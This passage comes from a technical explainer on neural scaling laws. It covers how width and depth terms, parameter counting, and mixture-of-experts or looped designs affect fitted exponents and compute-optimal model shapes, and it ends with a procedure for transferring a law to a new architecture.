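| Checkpoint | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good shape, small model | 1 × 10²⁰ | 2.60 |
| Poor shape | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 |
| Good shape, larger model | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2.40 |

The bin method keeps all three checkpoints because each is alone in its bin. McLeish and colleagues instead use the lower convex hull of the losses, which is the line a string would follow if pulled tight underneath all the points. On a logarithmic compute scale, the hull between the two good models passes through a loss of 2.50 at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The poor shape lies above the hull, so it is left out.

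The hull rests on few points, and because it selects the lowest losses, it favours runs that did well by chance. Predicting the loss of a particular shape still requires a formula.

### How far the fitted exponent moves

McLeish and colleagues refitted the scaling law to different subsets of the Gemstones data and compared the exponent s in N ∝ C^s, where N is the best parameter count for compute C. As compute grows, the best number of tokens per parameter stays constant if s is 0.5 and falls if s is higher.

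With the convex hull, the best number of tokens per parameter was nearly constant, so s was close to 0.5. With the law that has width and depth terms, tokens per parameter fell as compute grew, so s was closer to Kaplan's 0.73. When compute rises 1,000-fold, the best model's parameter count grows about 32-fold if s is 0.5 and about 155-fold if s is 0.73. Lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of training also noticeably changed the recommended parameter count.

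McLeish's group say the hull is far more robust than bins to the choice of models. Removing a model that never touches the hull does not change it, but removing the longest or shortest runs cuts off one end of the compute range.

Fitting only the models of width 512 greatly reduced the exponent, and McLeish and colleagues conclude that scaling studies need diverse shapes. The result is weak evidence about depth itself, because only four models have that width. These have 11 to 14 layers and about 95 to 107 million parameters, so the fit estimated the effect of size from a 12% difference in parameter count.

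More varied sizes do not solve the problem if there are too few models. The same group picked five Gemstones that resembled five Chinchilla models in size and aspect ratio, and matched their training lengths. Fitting only the five models from each family raised the exponent for Chinchilla and lowered it for the Gemstones. But Choshen, Zhang and Andreas had called five models ample in an earlier guide to scaling laws.

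Chinchilla's full dataset is steadier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (September 2025) compares three ways of counting the Chinchilla models' parameters, which differ by up to 15.2%. In all three cases, the fitted constants agreed within their errors and the best number of tokens per parameter stayed near 20. The study then distorted the parameter counts deliberately:

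| Distortion of N | Effect on the fitted law |
|---|---|
| Multiply every count by the same factor | A changes, but the exponent hardly moves |
| Add or subtract up to 40 million parameters | The exponent on N moves from 0.20 to 0.48 |
| Stretch or compress the differences between sizes | The exponent changes in inverse proportion to the stretch |
| Add random noise | All the constants become less certain |

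These results help explain when poor shapes distort a fixed-shape law. A poorly shaped model behaves like a well-shaped model with fewer parameters. If every model is equally far from the best ratio, each effective parameter count shrinks by the same factor, and the constant A compensates. If the shapes get worse as the models grow, the effective counts grow more slowly than the actual counts, and the law gets the wrong exponent. The law can still predict well at any scale in the first case, but in the second its predictions get worse the further it extrapolates.

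### Leaving out one shape

To test whether a law predicts new shapes, one can remove every checkpoint of one shape, refit the law and predict the losses of the missing model. A random split of checkpoints cannot show this. Models with nearly the same shape should be removed together. Leaving out the 12-layer Gemstone of width 512 is a weak test if the 11-layer and 13-layer versions remain in the fit.

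This test also shows which models most influence the fit. In a law with a 1/ℓ term, that term is 0.33 for the 3-layer Gemstone model, 0.083 for a 12-layer model and 0.0125 for the 80-layer one. The shallowest models therefore have by far the most influence on the depth coefficient. If the coefficient changes sharply without them, the 1/ℓ form probably does not hold over the whole range of depths.

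### Predicting larger models

The next test is to fit the law to small models and use it to predict the loss of larger ones. This is closer to how developers use scaling laws, and most of the validated laws in the survey by Li and colleagues were tested this way. The survey found no consensus on how far a law can extrapolate, and only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model above 2 billion parameters.

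A law with no shape terms can be a hard baseline to beat in this test. If its average error on the larger models is 0.6%, that is 0.015 nats at a loss of 2.5 nats. If L₀ is 1.8, reducing the loss by that much takes about 14% more compute.

That error is about as large as the effect of halving the aspect ratio in the standard DepthBench models, so adding shape terms would improve the average prediction only a little. The average can hide a pattern, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether the errors look random, because systematic errors suggest that the formula is missing something. For shape, the natural check is to plot each error against the logarithm of the aspect ratio. If the law predicts too low a loss for both the widest and the deepest models, it needs a shape term even when its average error is small.

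### Predicting an extreme shape

The hardest test uses a shape far outside the fitted range. Kaplan's comparison of a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 and one with 48 layers of width 1,600 is a good example, because both have about 1.4 billion layer weights. The table applies the law with 1/m and 1/ℓ terms, using the coefficients Liu and Gore fitted to Chinchilla's models.

| Part of the loss (nats) | 1,600 × 48 | 4,288 × 6 |
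|---|---|---|
| Width part, 381/m | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Depth part, 2.98/ℓ | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Size term | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The predicted gap is 0.29 nats, or 0.85 with the Pythia coefficients. Kaplan's group measured a gap of at most about 0.07. The stated error in the depth coefficient, ±0.21, changes the prediction by only 0.03 nats, so it cannot explain the difference.

The old training setup could explain part of the discrepancy. Kaplan's models trained on at most 23 billion tokens, or about 16 tokens per parameter at this size. The 1/m and 1/ℓ terms describe large models after long training, so a deep model's advantage may not have fully appeared. The learning rate may also have suited one shape better than the other. But in runs by Dey's group, the newer CompleteP rules lowered the loss of a 32-layer model by only 0.016 nats, which suggests that better settings would not add 0.2 nats to the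 gap.

The CompleteP runs also suggest that the training setup doesn't explain the law's error, because the law overstated the penalty for their 179-layer model about fourfold even with modern settings.

One explanation is that the law lacks a term in N like the one in the Gemstones law. Suppose such a term accounted for three quarters of the size term and the width and depth coefficients were a quarter as large. If we ignore small differences in size, the law would then predict gaps of 0.07 nats for Kaplan's pair and 0.046 for Dey's, both in line with the measurements. But it would fit the moderate pairs from DepthBench and from Fahim and Karim less well, predicting gaps of about 0.005 and 0.004 nats where the measured gaps were 0.023 and 0.015. These two measured gaps are close to the variation between seeds, so they don't rule out the explanation.

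The other possibility is that the 1/ℓ form fails for shallow models. Chinchilla's data cannot test this, because every model in it has at least 8 layers, and one with a width of 4,288 would have at least 39. The table shows how much the form matters by comparing other depth terms, with the width term unchanged. Each replacement has the same slope as 2.98/ℓ at 32 layers, so a small percentage change in depth there has the same effect on loss.

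| Form of the depth part | Drop in loss from 24 to 44 layers | Predicted gap for Kaplan's pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(ℓ − 2) | 0.057 | 0.45 |
| 1/ℓ | 0.056 | 0.29 |
| 1/√ℓ | 0.056 | 0.13 |
| −ln ℓ | 0.056 | 0.04 |

The four forms agree to within 0.001 nats on how much depth helps between 24 and 44 layers, but their predictions at 6 layers differ by a factor of ten. The logarithm predicts this pair best, although it cannot be right at every depth because it implies that loss falls without limit as layers are added. The ℓ − 2 version that Liu and colleagues tried makes the prediction worse.

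The law therefore most likely fails because its form is wrong outside the range it was fitted on, and the old training setup probably accounts for a few hundredths of a nat at most. Retraining Kaplan's pair with modern settings, more tokens and a separate learning-rate search for each shape would test this directly. Adding 12-layer and 24-layer models of the same size would show whether the penalty grows like 1/ℓ or more slowly.

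### Conflicting advice at larger scale

Laws that predict nearly the same loss can imply opposite changes in the best shape as models grow. The table shows how the best aspect ratio changes under each law when the parameter count rises 100-fold.

| Law | Recommended ratio as models grow | Change over a 100-fold increase in N |
|---|---|---|
| 1/m + 1/ℓ, fixed exponents | Constant | None |
| Width and depth terms, free exponents | Rises slowly | About 1.35 times |
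| Gemstones law with a term in N | Rises slowly | Small |
| Depth rule fitted by Levine and colleagues | Rises fast | 3.8 times, from 36 at 1 billion parameters to 138 at 100 billion |
| Scaling advice from Fahim and Karim | Rises fast | About 3.5 times |
| Conditional law, with standard layers | Rises fast | 10 times |
| Gemstones law without a term in N | Falls towards zero | Not stated |
| Aspect-ratio factor | Always the lowest ratio allowed | None |

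Two of these laws came from the same Gemstones data and differ by one term. The disagreement arises partly because loss is nearly flat around the best shape. With a size term of 0.3 nats, the 1/m + 1/ℓ law gives a loss only 0.01 nats above the minimum when the ratio is 1.7 times too high or too low. A law that predicts loss to within 0.01 nats can therefore be wrong about the best ratio by a factor of 1.7.

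In the worst case, the estimated best ratio errs in opposite directions at the two ends of the size range. Over a 30-fold range, a constant best ratio would then appear to rise or fall threefold, or roughly as N^0.3 or N^(−0.3). This error is large enough to account for most of the disagreement in the table. Extrapolating the false trend over another 100-fold increase in size would make the recommended ratio wrong by a further factor of about four.

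Laws that use only N and D have a similar problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for every set of constants that fitted as well as the standard procedure's result, then extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute that these equally good fits predicted for reaching the same loss varied by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on which of the four datasets was used. Better optimisation does not always remove the ambiguity, since two fits to synthetic data differed 75-fold in predicted compute even though both were within 1% of the lowest possible error.

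The constants can compensate for one another in this way because the good fits lie along a narrow, curved region instead of around a single point. Along that region, a lower L₀ goes with a smaller exponent, as in the example with three values of L₀. Width and depth terms add more trade-offs, especially when the fitted models have similar proportions.

A developer can measure this ambiguity for shape, as Mlodozeniec and Frei do for loss, by collecting all the fits whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest error. The developer then calculates the best aspect ratio from each fit at the target size and reports the highest and lowest. If some of these fits imply a rising ratio and others a falling one, the data do not justify changing the ratio as the model grows. In that case, it is better to use the compute for a small sweep of shapes at the largest feasible size and add the results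 to the fit.

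## When a fixed-shape law misleads about a new architecture

A developer with a reliable law in N and D for standard transformers will want to reuse it for the next design, because refitting takes many training runs. The transferred law can fail in four ways. It may include the wrong parameters in N, use the wrong compute per token, or rely on fitted constants that no longer hold. The shape with the lowest loss may also have changed, so that a test at the old proportions misestimates the new design's gain. The table gives a documented case of each.

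| What fails | Documented case | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Five small transformers, counted with and without embeddings | The best N grows as C^0.49 with them and C^0.74 without |
| Compute | 6ND applied to every weight of a mixture-of-experts model | About 17 times too high |
| Constants | Token advice for ordinary models, applied to a model with 32 experts | 5 tokens per active parameter instead of 20 |
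| Best shape | Attention Residuals, as the aspect ratio falls from 76 to 28 | Loss falls by 0.033 nats, but rises by 0.023 in the standard design |

### Embeddings and the dispute over model size

To work out how much of the gap between Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and Hoffmann's 0.50 comes from leaving out embeddings, Pearce and Song wrote a model's total parameters as

N_total = N_layers + ω × N_layers^(1/3)

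The last term is the embedding table, whose size is proportional to width. At a fixed aspect ratio, width grows as the cube root of the layer weights, so the table does too. For Chinchilla's models, ω is about 47,500.

| Layer weights | Embedding table | Embeddings as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10.2 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% |
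| 1 billion | 47 million | 4.5% |

In a tiny model that is nearly all embedding table, raising the total parameter count by 10% means raising the layer weights by about 33%. Among small models, the best number of layer weights therefore grows faster with compute than the best total. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the exponent is 0.51 for total parameters and 0.76 for the layer weights of the smallest models. Kaplan's models started at 768 parameters, so many of them were small enough for this to apply.

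Pearce and Song also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The exponent from these runs was 0.49 when embedding parameters were counted and 0.74 when they were not. Because the models were tiny and read only 16 tokens at a time, the results are better evidence that the mechanism is real than of how much of the gap it explains.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) give better evidence on the shares in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs, changing Kaplan's setup one step at a time. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

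| Setup | Exponent of the best N | Best tokens per parameter, across all budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output matrix | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also match the learning-rate warm-up to model size | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the settings for each size, with no lowering | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The first exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan's group measured 0.88 and then corrected it to 0.73 to account for their large batches. Counting the output matrix removes 0.13 of the 0.34 difference between the first and last rows, more than any other single step. Training settings that hurt small models explain most of the rest. For example, Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best training run for some of the small models.

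The correct compute count includes the output matrix but not the input embedding table. Porian and colleagues found that leaving out the output matrix undercounts compute by about 10% in large models and 90% in the smallest. Evidence is still mixed on whether the size term should include embeddings.

A new tokenizer can bring the problem back in larger models, because the factor ω is proportional to vocabulary size. With 200,000 tokens instead of Chinchilla's 32,000, the embedding table would have as many weights as the layers when the layers have about 160 million weights, rather than 10 million.

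Converting an old law from one parameter count to the other also requires assuming a shape. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) converts Henighan's laws for images and video to total parameters by assuming an aspect ratio of 5. The estimated size of the embedding table grows as the cube root of that ratio, so assuming twice the true ratio makes the estimate 26% too large.

### Idle experts and repeated layers

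A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward block in some or all of its layers with many separate blocks, called experts. A small router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters that one token uses, called active parameters, can be a small fraction of the total. A dense model has no routing.

A looped transformer does the reverse. It runs some layers more than once, so a token passes through more layers than the model stores. A 12-layer model that runs its whole stack twice stores half the weights of a 24-layer model but needs about as much compute per token, so 6ND gives about half its true compute.

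Researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other organisations combined both ideas in *SMELT* (2026). One of their unlooped MoE models has 12 layers of width 1,280 and 192 experts per layer, of which each token uses 8. It stores 3.87 billion weights outside its embeddings and needs 1.33 billion training FLOPs per token. Multiplying its stored weights by 6 gives 23 billion FLOPs per token, about 17 times the actual figure.

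The looped version runs the middle six layers twice, so each token passes through 18 layers. To offset the extra compute, the researchers reduced the model's width to 1,056, then raised the number of experts to 288 to make up for the lost weights. They also adjusted the attention heads to keep the key-value cache about the same size. Compute per token was within about 3% of the original.

They trained models with up to 54 billion stored weights and fitted a separate law in Chinchilla's form to each architecture. The looped models needed 6.8% to 18.0% less compute to reach the same loss, and this reduction grew with the amount of training compute.

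The result depends on matching all three quantities. *SMELT* summarises earlier studies that matched fewer of them and disagreed. In *Parcae* (2026), Prairie and colleagues kept the stored weights fixed and found that the best number of passes grows with compute, but each extra pass also raised compute per token. Schwethelm and colleagues kept compute per token fixed in dense models, so the looped models had fewer weights, and they performed worse. They estimated that a block run r times is worth about r^0.46 separate blocks. By that estimate, two passes through one block use as much compute as two separate blocks but are worth only about 1.38 blocks.

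Total and active parameters both affect the loss of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, so neither count alone can serve as N in a scaling law. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compares formulas for the loss of MoE models trained on the same number of tokens. Active parameters alone gave a fit score of 0.641, and adding a measure of sparsity raised it to 0.944. A formula with total parameters, active parameters and their product scored 0.988, but these inputs were so strongly correlated that the individual coefficients mean little.

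Better variables can let one scaling law cover several designs. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, varied how many experts each token used and how many layers had experts. Each variant had a different loss surface when they modeled loss using model size and number of experts, but the surfaces nearly coincided when they used compute per token and the ratio of total parameters to compute instead.

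### How mixture-of-experts laws changed

Clark and colleagues trained 168 models, with up to 512 experts per routed layer and three ways of choosing among them. Their basic law, with E for the number of experts and N for active parameters, is

log L = a log N + b log E + c × log N × log E + d

Here b is negative, so more experts lower the loss, but the benefit shrinks as N grows because the fitted c was positive. The full version also limits the effect of very small and very large E. This version predicted that routing would stop helping at 937 billion active parameters for the best method and at about 85 billion for the other two.

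Every model was trained on 130 billion tokens, regardless of its size. For a model with 937 billion active parameters, that is 0.14 tokens per parameter, far fewer than developers would choose. Clark's group warned that the limits depend strongly on the number of tokens and should rise with more training.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, reversed the conclusion by letting both training length and expert size vary. They replaced each standard expert with G smaller ones and let each token use G times as many, which leaves the active parameters unchanged. Their law, in which N counts all the experts, is

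L = L₀ + (a + g/G^γ)/N^α + b/D^β

MoE models did worse than dense ones in short runs but gained more from extra tokens. When model size, number of training tokens and expert size were all optimized, an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs matched a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. A dense model was predicted to need more than 40 times as much compute to match an MoE model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs.

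The reversal is convincing, but the figure of 40 is much less certain. By the 6ND estimate, their largest MoE runs used less than 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the prediction extrapolates about 100,000-fold in compute. Their fit also has an irreducible loss L₀ of 0.47 nats and exponents below 0.15, which looks like the same trade-off between L₀ and the exponents that makes fits to dense models ambiguous. The law is also a fixed-shape law, because the group assumed a width of 64 times the number of layers.

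Later studies confirmed that the advantage grows with compute. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fitted one law to more than 280 dense and MoE runs. The law's exponents on N and D both depend on the number of experts. Adding experts moves the best split of compute towards fewer active parameters and more tokens.

| Training budget (FLOPs) | Best tokens per parameter, dense | Best tokens per active parameter, 32 experts |
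|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 5.7 | 37 |
| 10²¹ | 5.1 | 20 |
| 10²² | 4.7 | 11 |

At 10²¹ FLOPs, the best dense model has 5.7 billion parameters and trains on 29 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts has 2.85 billion active parameters and trains on 58 billion tokens. The gap between the two columns shrinks from about 6.5-fold to 2.4-fold, so multiplying the dense recommendation by a constant would also fail. The dense model's ratio of tokens to parameters is only about a quarter of Chinchilla's 20, so the shift is more informative than the absolute values.

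Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group and measured efficiency leverage, the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. Leverage rose as a power of the compute budget, and it also rose as the share of active experts fell. Their law predicted a leverage of more than 7 at 10²² FLOPs for a design with 3.1% of its experts active. They then trained such a model, with 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model reached a slightly lower loss. This tests the law on a new model, but it compares the two models at equal tokens rather than at each model's best split of compute.

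The laws differ on the best expert size. In Krajewski's formula, loss always falls as G rises, so only routing overhead limits G, and the recommended G climbs from 8 to 64 as budgets grow. Tian's group found that the best expert size does not depend on the budget. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) also reports a fixed optimum, at about seven active experts. Krajewski's group fitted their law to models with G between 1 and 16, and saw performance decline at G = 64 in a separate test of a narrow model. The later formulas include a term that rises with G, which makes them more credible outside the fitted range.

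Zhao and colleagues used 446 runs and added three variables to N and D: active parameters, the number of active experts, and the share of those experts that every token uses. Their formula's average error was 0.0059, against 0.0152 and 0.0179 for two earlier laws. It has 12 constants, so a somewhat better fit was likely, but it also predicted the loss of models with up to 9 billion parameters after being fitted to models with at most 3.4 billion. It has no separate terms for width and depth.

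*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error of an MoE model. The exponent on the amount of data is the same as for a dense model, provided N means active parameters, and the total number of experts enters only through a logarithm in a routing term. In its simplest form, that term rises slightly as experts are added, but in Clark's experiments extra experts lower the loss. The bound is therefore a poor reason to assume that only the constants change from dense to MoE models.

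### Designs that use depth differently

MoE models change which weights a token uses. Looped models, attention residuals and hybrids change what a layer contributes, which could shift the best aspect ratio. Liu and Gore predict that the exponents stay fixed and the depth coefficient c_ℓ changes in MoE and looped models too, but they report no measurements for any of these designs.

In the SMELT example, the ratio of width to executed layers fell from 107 to 59. Part of that drop comes from holding compute fixed. With 12 stored layers and 18 executed ones, the width must be divided by about √1.5, which gives 1,045, close to the 1,056 that the researchers used. They could have removed layers and kept more width, but their ablations favoured more depth relative to width than the unlooped model had. They also found that two passes worked better than three or four.

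The DepthBench sweep, which ran separate learning-rate searches, gives the clearest evidence that the best depth can change with the architecture. Attention Residuals kept improving up to 70 layers, while the standard design was already getting worse between 16 and 32.

The evidence is thinner for hybrids, which combine attention with another mechanism for carrying information along the text. McLeish and colleagues cite Zuo and colleagues (2025), who developed the Falcon-H1 hybrids and found that a deeper model with 1.5 billion parameters could match or beat models with 3 and 7 billion. This comparison across sizes does not identify the best aspect ratio or show whether a standard transformer would have gained as much from the same depth.

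Tay and colleagues compared a range of architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) and found that the best at one size was not always the best at another. Clark's group warned of the same problem with routing methods.

### What happens if a new design halves the depth coefficient

Suppose a new layer design halves c_ℓ and changes nothing else. If the size term is the sum of a 1/m part and a 1/ℓ part, the depth part is a third of it at the old best shape, so halving c_ℓ reduces the size term by a sixth (17%).

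Halving c_ℓ doubles the best aspect ratio, c_m/(2c_ℓ), from 64 to 128 with the Chinchilla coefficients. At fixed N, the best model is then 26% wider and 37% shallower. The size term at the best shape is proportional to the cube root of c_ℓ, so it falls by 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or 21%.

The table works this through for a model with about 5 billion layer weights.

| Design and shape | Width × layers | Width part (nats) | Depth part (nats) | Size term (nats) |
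|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, old best shape | 2,980 × 47 | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.191 |
| New design, old best shape | 2,980 × 47 | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.160 |
| New design, new best shape | 3,755 × 30 | 0.101 | 0.050 | 0.151 |

The difference is larger when measured in compute. If developers split compute optimally between N and D, the compute needed for a given loss is proportional to the cube of the size coefficient. The new design therefore needs 1.73 times less compute at the old shape and exactly 2 times less at its own best shape.

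Comparing the two designs at the same shape can also overstate the gain. The next table assumes that both keep the listed ratio at every size.

| Shared aspect ratio | Drop in the size term | Apparent compute advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6% | 1.19 times |
| 32 | 10% | 1.37 times |
| 64 (best for the old design) | 17% | 1.73 times |
| 128 (best for the new design) | 25% | 2.37 times |
| 256 | 33% | 3.38 times |
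| Each design at its own best | 21% | 2 times |

A very wide model loses a lot from lack of depth, so an improvement to depth looks large in such a model. A developer who tests only at an aspect ratio of 256 would credit the new layer with a 3.4-fold improvement. A fair comparison, with each design at its own best shape, would show a 2-fold improvement.

The example predicts a move towards wider models, but the published results from SMELT, Attention Residuals and the Falcon-H1 comparison all favour more depth. In the 1/m + 1/ℓ law, the best width-to-depth ratio can fall only if c_m shrinks or c_ℓ grows, so these designs cannot be halving c_ℓ.

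In DepthBench, the standard design's loss rises by 0.023 nats from 16 to 32 layers, and with c_m at 381, a c_ℓ of 2.85 reproduces that rise. With Attention Residuals, the loss falls by 0.033 nats instead. If Attention Residuals changed only c_ℓ, that coefficient would have to increase to 4.64 to produce this fall. But the increase would also raise the loss at 16 layers by 0.11 nats, and the measured loss there was 0.008 nats lower than the standard design's.

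Changing both coefficients fits the two shapes, with c_m at about 296 and c_ℓ at about 3.84, and lowers the best ratio from 67 to 39. But this version predicts that loss will rise by about 0.07 nats between 32 and 70 layers, while the measured loss kept falling.

New coefficients in the 1/m + 1/ℓ law were not enough here, but these models are small and the law is meant for large ones, so the mismatch does not refute fixed exponents in general. The law may fail because it lacks a term in N, which could also explain its errors on extreme shapes of the standard transformer. Or the standard design may have a training problem that gets worse with depth, which the new designs relieve and the 1/ℓ term does not describe. Either way, a developer should measure the direction of the shift rather than infer it from the claim that a design "improves depth".

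### What shape gains mean for forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress often treat a better architecture as algorithmic progress, meaning a factor that multiplies the effect of compute. The model's shape affects that factor in several ways.

Correcting a poor shape is a one-time gain. Under the 1/m + 1/ℓ law, moving from a ratio of 32 to the best value of 64 saves 14% of the compute, a factor of 1.16. A forecast that extends this gain into a yearly trend will be too optimistic. The gain can recur if the best ratio changes with size. A developer who kept one ratio while scaling up would then gradually lose efficiency and recover it on reshaping, which could look like a new advance.

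Part of a measured architectural gain may also come from the baseline's poor shape. In the halved-c_ℓ example, the layer design and the new shape together give a factor of 2, of which the new shape contributes a factor of 1.16. If a paper compares its new design with a badly proportioned baseline, its reported factor may already include the gain from a better shape. A forecaster who multiplies that factor by a separate gain from better shapes then counts the same improvement twice.

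A single factor is wrong when the advantage depends on compute. In Clark's law, the MoE advantage shrinks with model size at fixed tokens, but in later laws it grows with the budget. SMELT's savings of 6.8% to 18.0% (factors of 1.07 to 1.22) also grow. A forecast should therefore use the factor measured nearest its own budget and treat values from extrapolated laws, such as Krajewski's factor of 40, as much less certain.

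Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. SMELT's benchmark scores improved more than its improvement in loss would predict. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) predicted the scores of 92 open dense models on 12 benchmarks. Their predictions improved by 3% to 28% when they added architecture and data features, including data composition, to model size and training tokens. Because the added features included data, the improvement does not measure the contribution of architecture alone.

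### A procedure for transferring a law

1. **Recount N and the compute.** Record total parameters, active parameters and embeddings separately, along with stored and executed layers. Count FLOPs operation by operation, including the output matrix and attention's comparisons between tokens, and state the context length. If the new design's losses now fall on the old curve, the apparent change was only a counting error.

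2. **Retune training for both designs.** The learning-rate rules for width and depth are a starting point, but they were derived for standard layers. Tian's group found that MoE models prefer much larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense ones at large budgets, because each expert learns from only part of a batch. Their fitted settings worked when 4.7% to 10.9% of experts were active. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) finds that the best settings also shift with that share in ways that parameter counts, tokens and compute do not explain. Settings from one sparsity level may therefore fail at another.

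3. **Train a small grid of shapes.** Ratios of 16, 64 and 256 are a reasonable start. At about 400 million layer weights, these are 50 layers of width 816, 20 of width 1,280 and 8 of width 2,048. The spacing is wide because the 1/m + 1/ℓ law predicts a difference of only about 0.02 nats for a ratio twice too high or low, which is no larger than the variation between seeds. Train the old design on the same grid, repeat the middle shape with another seed, and add a smaller size to see whether the best ratio moves. If the best ratio lies at the edge of the grid, extend it.

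To vary training length, the SMELT researchers trained each model once at a constant learning rate and branched off six short runs that lowered the rate to finish training at different points. By their token counts, this takes less than half the training of six separate runs.

4. **Check whether a constant offset is enough.** Fit the old law to the new design's best shapes with only one free constant, a multiplier on the size term. Keep L₀ the same for both designs if they train on the same text, since the irreducible loss belongs to the data. Then plot the errors against N, D and the aspect ratio. A trend against N or D means that the exponents or the data term have changed, and a trend against the ratio means that the law needs shape terms. When Clark's group assumed that experts improve loss by the same factor at every model size, some predictions missed by more than 0.2 nats.

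5. **Predict a larger model before training it.** A 40-layer model of width 2,560 has eight times the weights of the grid's middle shape and the same ratio. Write down the predicted loss and its uncertainty first, and train the old design at that size too if the budget allows. Errors within the fitted range are a poor guide to this test. On Farseer's models, the error of Chinchilla's formula in *Skaling* was about three times as large in the farthest extrapolation as within the fitted range. The newer formula's error grew almost sixfold and lost nearly all of its lead.

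If the larger model misses its prediction by more than the variation between seeds, the developer should add its result to the fit and use the refitted law only near that size. If the prediction holds but the grid could not locate the best aspect ratio, the developer can trust the loss forecast for shapes like those tested and should keep the current one.
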